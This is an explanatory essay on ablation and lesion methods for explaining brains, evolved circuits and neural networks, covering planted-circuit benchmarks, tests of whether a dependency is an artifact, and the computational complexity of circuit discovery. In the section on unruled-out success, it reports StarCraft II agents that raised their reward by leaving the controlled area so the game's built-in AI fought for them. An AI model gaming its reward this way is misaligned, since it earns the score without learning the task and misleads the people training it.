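A method that named no areas would score 98 percent when one area was responsible, so a high score means little unless the method also found the right area. MAPP and MSA found it every time in the one-area simulations. With graded synergy and redundancy, they found both responsible areas but wrongly named 38 to 50 percent of the others. These false contributions were mostly small and together made up 8 to 19 percent of the total.

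LSC and LSM did badly because strokes follow blood vessels and tend to damage the same neighbouring areas together. An area that isn't responsible for a deficit can therefore look responsible if its neighbour is. Correcting for the total amount of damage raised LSM's accuracy in the one-area simulations, but only to 71 percent with a threshold and 62 percent with graded damage. The hammer blows in Brown's thought experiment could mislead an analyst in the same way if they usually hit two components at once. In software, an experimenter can damage each part alone, and in the one-area simulations this would have identified the right area every time. The results therefore give good reason to analyse accidental damage jointly, but little reason to avoid single lesions in software.

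The comparison also favored MAPP and MSA because the researchers prepared the training data for both in two or three ways and used whichever gave the most accurate results. With real patients, nobody could choose this way without already knowing the answer. Noise also increased the credit given to wrong areas. In the threshold simulations of redundancy, these areas received 12 percent of MSA's total credit without noise, 23 percent with 10 percent noise and 53 percent with 50 percent noise. For MAPP, the figure rose from 1 percent to 95 percent with only 10 percent noise. Zavaglia and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13 methods that found no clear advantage for the joint methods.

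### Agents with a hint on the screen

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in a trained system and test whether a removal experiment reveals it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents to imitate an expert player of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. A few pixels at the top of each frame showed which action the expert was most likely to take. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. All the agents played at least as well as a human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them.

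They then blurred one small patch of the image at a time. They chose blurring because a plain grey patch would introduce new edges and colours, which is the replacement-value problem again. The importance of a patch depended on how much the blur changed the scores that the network gave to the possible actions:

*importance* = ½ × sum over all actions of (*score with the original image* − *score with the blurred image*)²

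In all three games, this method clearly distinguished the agents that used the hints from the controls. Thirty-one students also watched videos of two Breakout agents and judged which had the more robust strategy. When the videos showed only the game, 35.5 percent chose the control agent. After the students saw the same videos with the important patches highlighted, 58.1 percent did.

The hint pixels were an easy target because they were separate from everything else on the screen. The opponent's paddle in Pong moves with the ball, and importance maps had not shown how much Delfosse and colleagues' agents relied on it. Importance maps also measure changes in the network's preferences, which may not affect how well it plays. Scrambling the hints during a game and recording the score would measure the effect on play directly.

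### Networks with a known program inside

A hint gives researchers a known input to look for, but the network's internal workings remain unknown. A tool called Tracr avoids this problem by translating a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that, unlike trained networks, the resulting networks have mostly zero weights and activations and use only a small part of their capacity. A method could do well on them by exploiting these properties.

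Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they ran both the program and the network on one input, but replaced the result of one program step, and the output of the matching part of the network, with those from a second input. Training penalised any difference between the two final outputs. For example, if the program counts the letters in a word and then doubles the count, swapping in the count from a five-letter word should make both outputs 10.

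This was not enough, because parts with no assigned step could still influence the answer. The researchers added another penalty:

*strictness penalty* = sum over all pairs (*b*, *s*) of the difference between the correct output for *b* and the network's output for *b* when an unassigned part has its value from *s*

The collection has 86 small networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John. Each contains a known circuit, the parts and connections that carry out a task.

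The researchers tested several ways of finding these circuits on 16 of the networks. One, ACDC, works on connections much as Thompson's clamping program worked on cells. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its output. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every ablation from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each signal. A slower version uses integrated gradients, combining several of these estimates.

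ACDC found the circuits significantly better than subnetwork probing or ordinary attribution patching, but did not differ significantly from attribution patching with integrated gradients. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits identified by hand, had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. However, the planted networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they followed the program perfectly. This may have disadvantaged gradient-based methods in a way that ordinary networks would not.

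The replacement value mattered even when the circuit was known. When Gupta and colleagues used resampled or mean values, ablating a part affected the answers only if it belonged to the circuit. When they used zero, ablating parts outside the circuit also affected the answers. The strictness penalty allows a part outside the circuit to supply a constant that the rest of the network needs, and setting that part to zero removes the constant. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not fully describe these networks.

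### Known circuits and natural ones

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested circuit finders on one network with a planted circuit and on four ordinary language models. For the planted circuit, it measured the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should average 0.5.

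Ordinary models have no answer key, so the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. If *m* is the model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is:

*f* = (*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* with the whole model intact − *m* with everything ablated)

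The researchers calculated *f* for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and averaged its distance from 1. A score of 0 is best. These are some of the results for sentences like the one about Mary and John:

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Actually ablating each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
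| Attribution patching, value from a matched input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean value | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constant | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, best version | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Ablating each connection gave the best result on GPT-2 small and the worst on the planted circuit, where it tended to rank false connections above true ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because this method is slow. They also note that it measures each connection separately, so it may not predict the effect of removing several at once. But attribution patching did much better, and it also treats connections separately. The planted test used only one network, and even random rankings missed their expected average by 0.06, so small differences between the other methods may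 not mean much.

Ablating with mean or optimal values worked slightly better than ablating with values from matched inputs on the planted circuit, but much worse on GPT-2 small. The faithfulness test ablated connections with values from matched inputs, which favoured methods that had used the same values in their search. A high faithfulness score therefore shows that a circuit preserves the behaviour under one kind of ablation. The method that found the circuit may not be the best at finding a known mechanism.

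Later in 2025, three teams entered eight new methods in a competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the earlier ones. Several improved on the earlier faithfulness scores. One of them filters out connections that are helpful in some samples of the data and harmful in others. Another method, which removes whole paths through the network, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where random rankings scored 0.72. None of the new methods has a score for the planted circuit, so it is unclear whether they are also better at finding a known mechanism.

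In another part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues searched two language models for a signal that represents carrying the one in two-digit addition. The results were no better than chance in one model and only slightly encouraging in the other. Without an answer key, it is unclear whether the methods missed the signal or the models add numbers some other way.

### How planted mechanisms differ from natural ones

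Gupta and colleagues showed that their networks resemble ordinary trained networks more closely than Tracr's do, in both the distribution of their weights and their response to ACDC. But each network is very small and does only one task, while a language model uses the same parts for many tasks.

Training these networks to match a program also discourages some of the features that make natural networks hard to analyse. One is self-repair, in which a later part makes up for a change in an earlier one. Training penalises this because the network's output would no longer match the program's. The strictness penalty also discourages unassigned parts from making small contributions. A method that finds the circuits in these networks may therefore still fail on a network with backup heads or a mechanism spread across many parts.

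Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. That is reasonable if the planted networks are easier in every respect, but their small gradients suggest they are not. A method that depends on gradients could therefore fail on them and still work on an ordinary model.

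## When does a dissection tell a legitimate mechanism from an artifact?

A planted circuit comes with an answer key that lists the parts a network uses. There is no such key for whether a solution *should* use them. People who dissect a system often settle that question with a short argument:

1. Performance fell when the experimenter removed X, so the solution relies on X.
2. X is not part of the intended solution, so the success is an artifact.

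Both inferences can fail. If the removal also damaged something besides X, the lower score doesn't show that the solution relies on X. And there may have been no intended solution, because the people who set the task chose a score without saying which ways of earning it they would accept.

### Damage beyond the target

Animal experiments show that damage to one brain area can affect others. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a case in which silencing part of a songbird's forebrain disrupted its behaviour by indirectly changing activity in a downstream area. The behaviour recovered once that area had readjusted. Recovery after a permanent lesion is ambiguous too, because the lost area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have taken over its function.

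A lesion that is too large or too small can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate what a region does. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of experiments on the part of the brain that processes sound, explains that every method of silencing a region involves a trade-off. If researchers try to silence the whole region, they may also silence its neighbours and exaggerate the loss. If they spare some of it, the rest may be enough to sustain the behaviour, and they will underestimate the region's role.

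In software, an unusual replacement value can do similar damage. The remedy is to test the effect of X's absence separately from the disturbance of removing it. For example, reloading an evolved oscillator with the soldering iron already off showed that it didn't need the iron.

### Success that nobody ruled out

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of AI systems that succeeded in unexpected ways. In one, researchers were training agents to command army units in small StarCraft II battles. The rewards rose, and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and did the fighting.

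The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues therefore list the case as a breach of the environment's limits, but they say the same behaviour would have counted as exploiting a badly defined reward if the researchers had instead subtracted points whenever the built-in AI took over. Under either category the behaviour is an artifact, because the purpose was to train agents to command units, and an agent that runs away hasn't learned to do that.

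A strategy can also fail because the mechanism it relies on isn't available where people meant to use it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, or put out their fireballs as they formed. These movements worked only because the imitation was inaccurate, so they were useless in the real game.

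Both verdicts are easy because everyone can agree on what each system was meant to do. If the StarCraft researchers had wanted to win battles by any means the software allowed, handing control to a better player would have been a sensible strategy.

### What makes a verdict reliable

The argument from removal to artifact is much safer when five conditions hold:

1. The removal is specific. It takes away X and disturbs as little else as possible.
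2. A control removal of similar size does little. If hiding any object on a screen halves an agent's score, hiding X reveals nothing about X in particular.
3. The experimenter has tried combinations. Otherwise a backup may conceal that the solution uses X, or X may matter only because it holds some other part in check.
4. The proposed mechanism predicts a new result, which a further experiment confirms.
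5. The claim names the conditions it covers, such as a range of temperatures, one version of a game or a set of inputs.

A new result matters because it is easy to find a mechanism that fits the old ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research teams that analysed how the same model performs the same task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between an explanation's accuracy, which is the probability it gives to the data it was built to fit, and its fruitfulness, which is the probability it gives to data nobody had at the time. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change to the explanation *E* would raise this quantity:

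*hv*(*E*) = log(*accuracy of E*) − *complexity of E*

Suppose an analyst thinks that a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle, but the agent still plays well when that paddle is hidden. The analyst could add that the agent remembers where the paddle usually goes. If the agent also copes with an opponent it has never met, the analyst could add that it guesses. Each addition makes the explanation fit the new result, but it also makes the explanation more complex and predicts nothing.

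The most useful predictions are the ones rival explanations disagree on, such as whether the CoinRun agent would stop at the end wall or run through it.

### Three hard cases

The five conditions give different results for the grey cells in Thompson's tone discriminator, Bird and Layzell's evolved radios, and the Pong agents that used the position of the opponent's paddle.

| | Grey cells | Radio | Pong paddle |
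|---|---|---|---|
| **Specific removal** | Mostly, but two wires in use run through the most important cell | No reported test with the PCs off | Yes, the hidden opponent keeps playing |
| **Control** | Clamping 68 other cells together had no visible effect | None reported | Indirect: agents trained without the paddle could play the altered game |
| **Combinations** | Yes, in repeated searches | None reported | Less necessary, because one type of agent has a readable decision tree |
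| **New result** | Changing delays in a simulation had similar effects | A hand near the board raised the output of many related circuits | Freezing the paddle also lowered scores |
| **Range** | One region of one chip, over about 10 °C | One laboratory, in samples of 2 milliseconds | Games against the standard opponent |

The evidence that Thompson's circuit relies on its grey cells is strong. The 68 harmless cells serve as a control by showing that clamping a cell doesn't in itself disrupt the chip, though they aren't an independent control, because the search selected them for being harmless.

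It's harder to say whether the circuit should rely on the grey cells. No wire connects them to the output, but that's a poor reason to single them out, because the properly wired cells in the circuit's timer depend on a physical effect that nobody has identified. The circuit's lower fitness in another region of the chip doesn't single them out either, because any of its cells could have been responsible. An experimenter could clamp the grey cells in the new region as well. If that did as much harm as it did in the original region, their influence would have survived the move, and the loss of fitness would probably have come from somewhere else.

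A change in behaviour on a new chip is also weaker evidence of exotic physics than it seems. *Evolution in Materio* describes an evolved oscillator whose frequency shifted slightly on a different chip, and takes this as further evidence that evolution was exploiting the physics of the transistors. But Whitley and colleagues saw a similar shift in an oscillator they built by hand, connecting all the cells in the central column of a chip so that each passed its signal to the next. On four chips of the same model, it ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz. The frequency of any oscillator that keeps time by the delays of its own components will vary from chip to chip.

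Whether such variation is a fault depends on the specified tolerance. All four chips would pass if the oscillator had to run between 9 and 10 MHz. If it had to stay within 1 percent of 9.5 MHz, two would fail, even though a person designed the circuit and every step of its operation is known.

The radios' unstable output was enough to show that they were failed oscillators, wherever the signal came from. Bird and Layzell also regard the radio as a new kind of sensor. That claim needs more evidence because it depends on the mechanism, and the hand test alone doesn't show that the signal came from the PCs.

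Reliance on the opponent's paddle is the best established of the three dependencies, and the hardest to call an artifact without qualification. In standard Pong the opponent follows the ball, so an agent that watches the opponent's paddle is using a true and reliable relationship. The mechanism is legitimate if the developers only want to win that game, but it is an artifact if they want an agent that can return a ball, because it fails when the opponent behaves differently. More removal experiments on the agent wouldn't settle which of these its developers wanted.

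### A resource or a defect?

Thompson thought that access to unplanned physical effects was the main reason for evolving circuits on real chips. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions between every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. That is impractical, so engineers divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and treat each part as a unit in a larger design. These restrictions rule out most of what the components can do. An evolutionary search doesn't need the restrictions because it only has to measure how the whole circuit behaves.

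Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the tone discriminator used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. He also cited earlier machines that produced complicated behaviour from few parts by letting them interact freely, such as the robot "tortoises" Grey Walter built in 1949.

Bird and Layzell support their case with the bones of the mammalian middle ear, which descend from bones that supported gills and later jaws in fish. Natural selection could put these bones to a new use because nothing had fixed their function in advance. The closest artificial precedent they know of is a device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed a limited current between platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where threads of metallic iron grew along the paths that carried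 the most current and dissolved elsewhere. When the device did what he wanted, he rewarded it with more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day he trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although he had given it no part for detecting sound.

*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues for designing algorithms and chips together, down to the lowest practical physical level, so that computers can use what silicon circuits do naturally. Engineers who worked this way would choose the physical effects deliberately, so they could measure them, state their limits and test each chip against those limits before selling it.

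Nobody can do that for an effect they haven't identified, which is the main reason for calling such a dependency a defect. A chip's manufacturer guarantees that its cells will act as logic gates within certain ranges of temperature and voltage, but not how much the activity of one cell will delay a signal in the next. The factory could change that delay in its next batch, and a circuit that relied on it might stop working. Dharna and colleagues describe the radio as cheating. They conclude from it that wiring, stray signals, laboratory conditions and people can all influence a score in the real world, so it is hard to predict which of them a search will use.

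Thompson accepted much of this. He called the tendency of evolved circuits to fit the exact conditions of their evolution "the outstanding problem" with leaving the search unconstrained. His remedy was to test candidates on several chips under varied conditions, but he was not certain it would work, because no experiment could include every combination.

The disagreement is therefore about whether broad testing can replace a guarantee. An engineer who understands the physical effect a circuit relies on can work out when that effect will disappear. Otherwise, the engineer knows only that the circuit worked under the conditions somebody tried. That may be good enough for a laboratory instrument that its owner checks every morning, but it would be hard to justify in a pacemaker. For a use like that, Thompson's timer has a defect even if it never fails, because nobody can name its physical basis.

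### Inputs tested and inputs allowed

Software tests can also miss situations that could occur. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives the example of a controller with two hazard sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1. The controller brakes when both read 0, steers when only the second reads 1, and otherwise continues. If the sensors always agree, either one is enough to tell braking from continuing, so a test would show that the other is unnecessary. Once they can disagree, the controller needs both. The ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong are like sensors that nearly always agree, so ordinary games reveal little about which one an agent is following.

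Simas measured this gap in a decision tree trained to recognise handwritten digits. Simas divided each 8-by-8-pixel image into 16 blocks of four pixels, added up the pixel values in each block and reduced each sum to one of four levels. After training the tree on 1,257 of these simplified images, Simas froze it and asked which blocks could be removed without losing any information that its predictions depended on. The tree was right about only 76.7 percent of the 540 test images, but this didn't matter because the aim was to preserve its predictions, including the wrong ones.

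The 540 held-out images gave 510 distinct inputs. If two inputs receive different predictions and differ only in, say, blocks 2, 7 and 9, at least one of those blocks has to stay, because removing all three would make the inputs identical. Each pair with different predictions gives a requirement like this. There were 21,203 different requirements, but all except 19 followed from stricter ones. Simas checked all 65,536 possible selections of blocks against these 19. The smallest selections that met them all had 11 blocks, and there were five of these.

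Software that uses the tree might accept any combination of four levels in 16 blocks, or about 4.3 billion possible inputs, but Simas did not have to run them all. Each path through the tree ends at a leaf, which gives the same prediction for every input whose values fall within certain ranges. To find out whether block 14 matters, one can look for two leaves with different predictions whose ranges overlap in all the other blocks. If they exist, some pair of inputs differs only in block 14 and receives different predictions. This tree had 121 leaves, so there were at most 7,260 pairs to compare.

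| Inputs covered | Blocks needed |
|---|---|
| 510 distinct held-out inputs | 11 |
| All 4.3 billion combinations | 15 |

Only block 13 is unnecessary for every possible input. The set of 11 blocks that Simas compared with the full result also leaves out blocks 1, 4, 5 and 14. For each of these four, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block but receive different predictions. One such pair proves that the block is necessary when all combinations are allowed.

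The count of 11 blocks is correct for the 510 real examples, and the count of 15 is correct for all 4.3 billion combinations. Some of those combinations don't look like plausible handwriting, so a user who expects only real digits may not need all 15 blocks. The number for plausible handwriting must lie between 11 and 15, because plausible inputs include the 510 real examples but not all the combinations. Finding it would require defining which inputs count as plausible and repeating the analysis for those.

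The result for the 510 inputs means that some rule could reproduce the tree's predictions from 11 blocks. A clamping experiment would measure something different, because holding the other five blocks at fixed values might give the original tree inputs that were not among the 510, and its predictions could change. This difference disappears when every combination of block values is allowed, because if the remaining blocks determine the prediction, fixing the removed ones at any allowed value doesn't change it.

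### What a clean dissection can miss

Block 14 is a small example of a mechanism that tests may never reveal. The decision tree contains questions about block 14 that change the tree's answer on inputs outside the 510. An analyst who had only those 510 could correctly show that 11 other blocks were enough to account for every prediction, and repeating the analysis on the same inputs would always confirm it. Simas could find the questions about block 14 because a decision tree is readable. In a large neural network, a mechanism that no test input activates could go unnoticed, however carefully researchers removed its parts.

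A system may have a second way of doing the same task that it uses only under some conditions. For example, a delivery robot might follow the walls by day and use the posters in the corridor when the lights are dim. If an experimenter removes the posters at noon, the robot will still find its way. It would be correct to conclude that the robot doesn't rely on posters in daylight, but it might still get lost that evening. Removing the posters in both bright and dim light would reveal the dependence, but the experimenter would have to think of varying the light.

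Testing every possible input would not remove this problem, because the surroundings can stay the same in every test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts a case in which evolved solutions had fewer rules than the task seemed to require. The researchers suspected an exploit and tested one of the solutions on all possible cases. It turned out that the solutions relied partly on implicit conditions outside the rules. If those conditions hold in every test case, a perfect score doesn't show how the rules would perform without them. Someone who wanted to use the rules elsewhere would have to run them in separately written software to find out.

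## How much work does a full explanation take?

Nobody can try every possible removal, even in a small circuit. Thompson's tone discriminator had 100 cells, so a search certain to find the smallest set that could do the job would have 2¹⁰⁰ sets to clamp, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At the five seconds per test that Thompson used during evolution, testing them all would take about 2 × 10²³ years, more than ten trillion times the age of the universe. The search would actually take even longer, because the clamping tests lasted more than five seconds and each cell could be clamped to either 0 or 1. Since each cell could be left unclamped, clamped to 0 or clamped to 1, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements.

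A program like Thompson's can try removing each of the 100 cells once in 100 tests, which takes a little over eight minutes at five seconds per test. Computer scientists call this kind of search greedy, because it keeps every removal that does no immediate harm without checking how it affects later removals. It's fast, but it may miss the smallest circuit that works.

### How a greedy search goes wrong

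Suppose part A can do a job alone, and parts B and C can do it together. A search that removes one part at a time might start with A. It then has to keep both B and C, although A would have been enough. Removing B or C first would have left only A, but 100 parts can be ordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways, which is too many to try.

When parts cancel each other's effects, there may be no order that works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy circuit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six parts. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1.

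| Part | What it outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | The second input |
| 2 and 3 | The first input |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if the two inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | Always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals the second input. Part 1 could do this alone, but a greedy search can remove only part 6. Removing part 1 makes the output always 0, and removing part 2, 3, 4 or 5 leaves its partner uncancelled. The search therefore stops with five parts, regardless of the order it uses or the number of passes it makes.

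To get further, it would have to remove parts 2 and 3 together, or 4 and 5 together. A circuit with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, which is manageable, but parts can also cancel in larger groups. Even a minimal sufficient set, from which nothing more can be removed, may not be the smallest. In the toy circuit, parts 2 and 4 form a minimal sufficient set, but part 1 is sufficient by itself.

### Vital sets and degenerate circuits

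A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be quick to solve. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) gives the example of finding the shortest route on a road map. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of places, but a well-known method finds the shortest one in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of places. Ramaswamy asked whether a similar shortcut exists for neural circuits.

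Ramaswamy calls a set of neurons a degenerate circuit if the behaviour continues when an experimenter silences all the others. A vital set contains at least one neuron from every degenerate circuit, so silencing the whole set always stops the behaviour. In the smoke alarm from the first section, the siren and either detector form a degenerate circuit. The siren is a vital set by itself, and the two detectors together are another.

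By Ramaswamy's definition, someone has a comprehensive understanding of a circuit if they can quickly answer six questions about such sets. These include finding the smallest degenerate circuit and finding every neuron that is vital by itself. To say how hard such questions are, computer scientists sort problems into classes:

- **P:** a program can solve the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube.
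- **NP:** a program can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly, though finding the evidence may take far longer.
- **coNP:** a program can check the evidence for a "no" that quickly, so one counterexample settles the matter.
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** the problem asks whether some choice works in every possible case.
- **#P:** the problem asks how many solutions an NP problem has.
- **PSPACE:** a program can solve the problem with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, however long it runs.

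A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in the class. A hard problem that belongs to the class is *complete*. Nobody has proved that NP contains problems outside P, but most computer scientists believe it does.

Ramaswamy proved that none of the six questions has a fast general method unless P equals NP. Silencing each neuron in turn is not enough to find the individually vital ones, because a neuron may be necessary in the intact circuit without being vital. In the toy circuit, removing part 1 spoils the output, yet parts 2 and 4 would work on their own. If adding parts could never stop a circuit from working, one test per neuron would be enough.

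Ramaswamy concludes that a general method would need exponentially many experiments, but this kind of proof shows only that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the circuit's size. Showing that the growth must be exponential requires a stronger assumption, which is also widely believed. The results hold even for someone with the full wiring diagram and an exact simulation, so better instruments would not help.

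The practical limit is much lower in living animals. A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, and 80 years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so an experimenter who silenced one neuron every second for a lifetime would not reach them all.

### Loops, layers and inputs

Loops make the problem harder still. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) studies a simple model in which each neuron is on or off and reacts to its neighbours' states one step earlier. In this model, just deciding whether the output neuron will ever switch on after the input neuron does is PSPACE-complete, even if no neuron has more than six connections. A circuit of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and it may pass through an enormous number of them before the output switches on.

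Testing whether a set of neurons is sufficient means answering the same question about the neurons that remain. Sharma and Srivastava found that this makes four of Ramaswamy's six questions PSPACE-hard too. Predicting the behavior of a circuit without loops is easy because each neuron has to be calculated only once.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many such questions for multilayer perceptrons, which have no loops and form part of every transformer. The answers depend on whether the result must hold for one known input or for all possible inputs.

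| Question | One known input | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can ablating at most a given number of neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can clamping at most a given number of neurons change it? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits of at most a given size are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
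| Does the output survive every loss of up to a given number of neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it cannot lose | P | Unknown |

The top row shows why testing a circuit on examples is much easier than guaranteeing that it works on every input. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but for all inputs even the check is hard. The difficulty remains when the network is shallow, and for most of these questions it also remains when a circuit slightly larger than the smallest is acceptable.

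Deciding whether an input can be removed is no easier. Simas proved that checking whether a system can do without one input is coNP-complete if a compact circuit computes its decisions. The system needs the input if two cases that differ only in that input get different decisions, as in the pairs for the digit classifier in the previous section. To prove that the system doesn't need it, one has to show that no such pair gets different decisions, and with 30 other on-or-off inputs there are about a billion pairs. The check can be quick if no part of the circuit uses the input, or if the system has a simple structure like the classifier's.

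*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by the computational complexity of explaining their decisions. Checking whether a given set of input features is enough to determine the decision is in P for decision trees and simple linear models, but coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. This fits the common view that trees and linear models are easier to understand, although Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the same as difficulty for a person.

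### What worst-case results imply

These results all concern the hardest cases. If P and NP differ, the results rule out a method that is both fast and correct for every circuit, but they do not show how long any particular circuit will take to analyze. They also describe how difficulty grows with size, so they do not rule out testing all 1,024 combinations of lesions in a ten-neuron controller.

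It is an open question whether ordinary circuits resemble the hard ones. Ramaswamy, whose hard circuits look simple, expects circuits that do more complex things to be at least as hard. But a family of simple-looking circuits can also contain easy cases. Adolfi and colleagues add that existing search methods often give conflicting results for trained networks or find circuits that fail on new inputs, as one would expect if the problem were hard in practice. The conflicting results have other possible causes, such as different replacement values or several circuits that work equally well.

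The PSPACE result applies mainly to behaviour that may appear after a very long time. If an output has to arrive within a fixed number of steps, an experimenter can run the circuit for that long and see whether it does.

### Asking for less

The last row of the table above describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. To find one among Thompson's cells, an experimenter can put the cells in any order and clamp the first *k* of them. The circuit works when *k* = 0 and fails when *k* = 100, so somewhere in between, clamping one more cell must make it fail. Testing *k* = 50 halves the range, and each later test halves it again, so seven tests are enough. Ramaswamy puts the number at about 40 for a hundred billion neurons.

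The result is a working circuit that fails if one particular cell is removed, though many of its other cells may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of ACDC, the greedy method for finding circuits in trained networks. ACDC runs too quickly to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look minimal on the inputs tested.

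Averages are also easier to approximate than smallest sets. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) note in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to calculate in general, but that efficient approximations exist in some cases. A random sample of orders is enough to estimate an average. They also proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can come reasonably close to the smallest set of inputs that makes a decision very likely.

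These are approximate costs for a circuit like Thompson's, at five seconds per test:

| Goal | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A working circuit with one cell it can't lose | 7 | 35 seconds |
| One greedy pass | 100 | 8 minutes |
| Greedy passes repeated until no single cell can go | At most 5,050 | 7 hours |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | 99,000 | 6 days |
| The smallest working set, by trying them all | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²³ years |

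If every cell's effect on the score lies between 0 and 1, sampling 1,000 orders gives a standard error of at most 0.016 for each Shapley value. That would be precise enough to find the main cells, but not those in the top left corner whose individual effects Thompson could barely measure.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in image-recognition networks in two ways. The ordinary search tested each removal on sample images. The other took more computing time but gave certainty, because it used a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a whole range of inputs at once. They joined the network and the proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and had the verifier prove that the two outputs never differed by more than a set amount for any image close to the samples.

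| Images | Sampled circuits that passed the stricter test | Average time, sampled | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits passed by construction, and they were only slightly larger. For the digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the circuits from the ordinary search. The extra three or so neurons evidently mattered for images that the ordinary search had not sampled.

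Whether a circuit matches the network can also depend on the replacement value. Hadad and colleagues found circuits by replacing the missing signals with zero or with averages, but only 33 to 63 percent of those circuits still matched the network across the whole range of values those signals could take.

The verifier also helps with the problem of cancelling parts. It can check whether a circuit matches the network on every input in a region, whatever combination of possible values replaces the missing signals. Hadad and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, adding parts to a circuit that passes this test never makes it fail, so one greedy pass always produces a minimal sufficient set.

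To find out whether a smaller circuit exists, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets, which are much like Ramaswamy's vital sets. Every working circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set. In the smoke alarm, the blocking sets are the siren alone and the pair of detectors, so a working alarm needs at least two parts. They listed the blocking sets of up to three parts and calculated the smallest selection that included at least one part from each. In some runs the greedy circuit was that size, which proved that no smaller one would work.

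All this took up to an hour and a half per circuit for small networks. Verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models.

### Working out what the parts do

After finding a small circuit, someone still has to explain it. *Neural system prediction and identification challenge* describes 20 specialists' attempts to work out what artificial neural networks did. They had the complete wiring and activity, and could probe the networks as they liked. Only one specialist came close, on a network with seven neurons. That specialist studied the connections before looking at the activity, but the same approach failed on the other networks.

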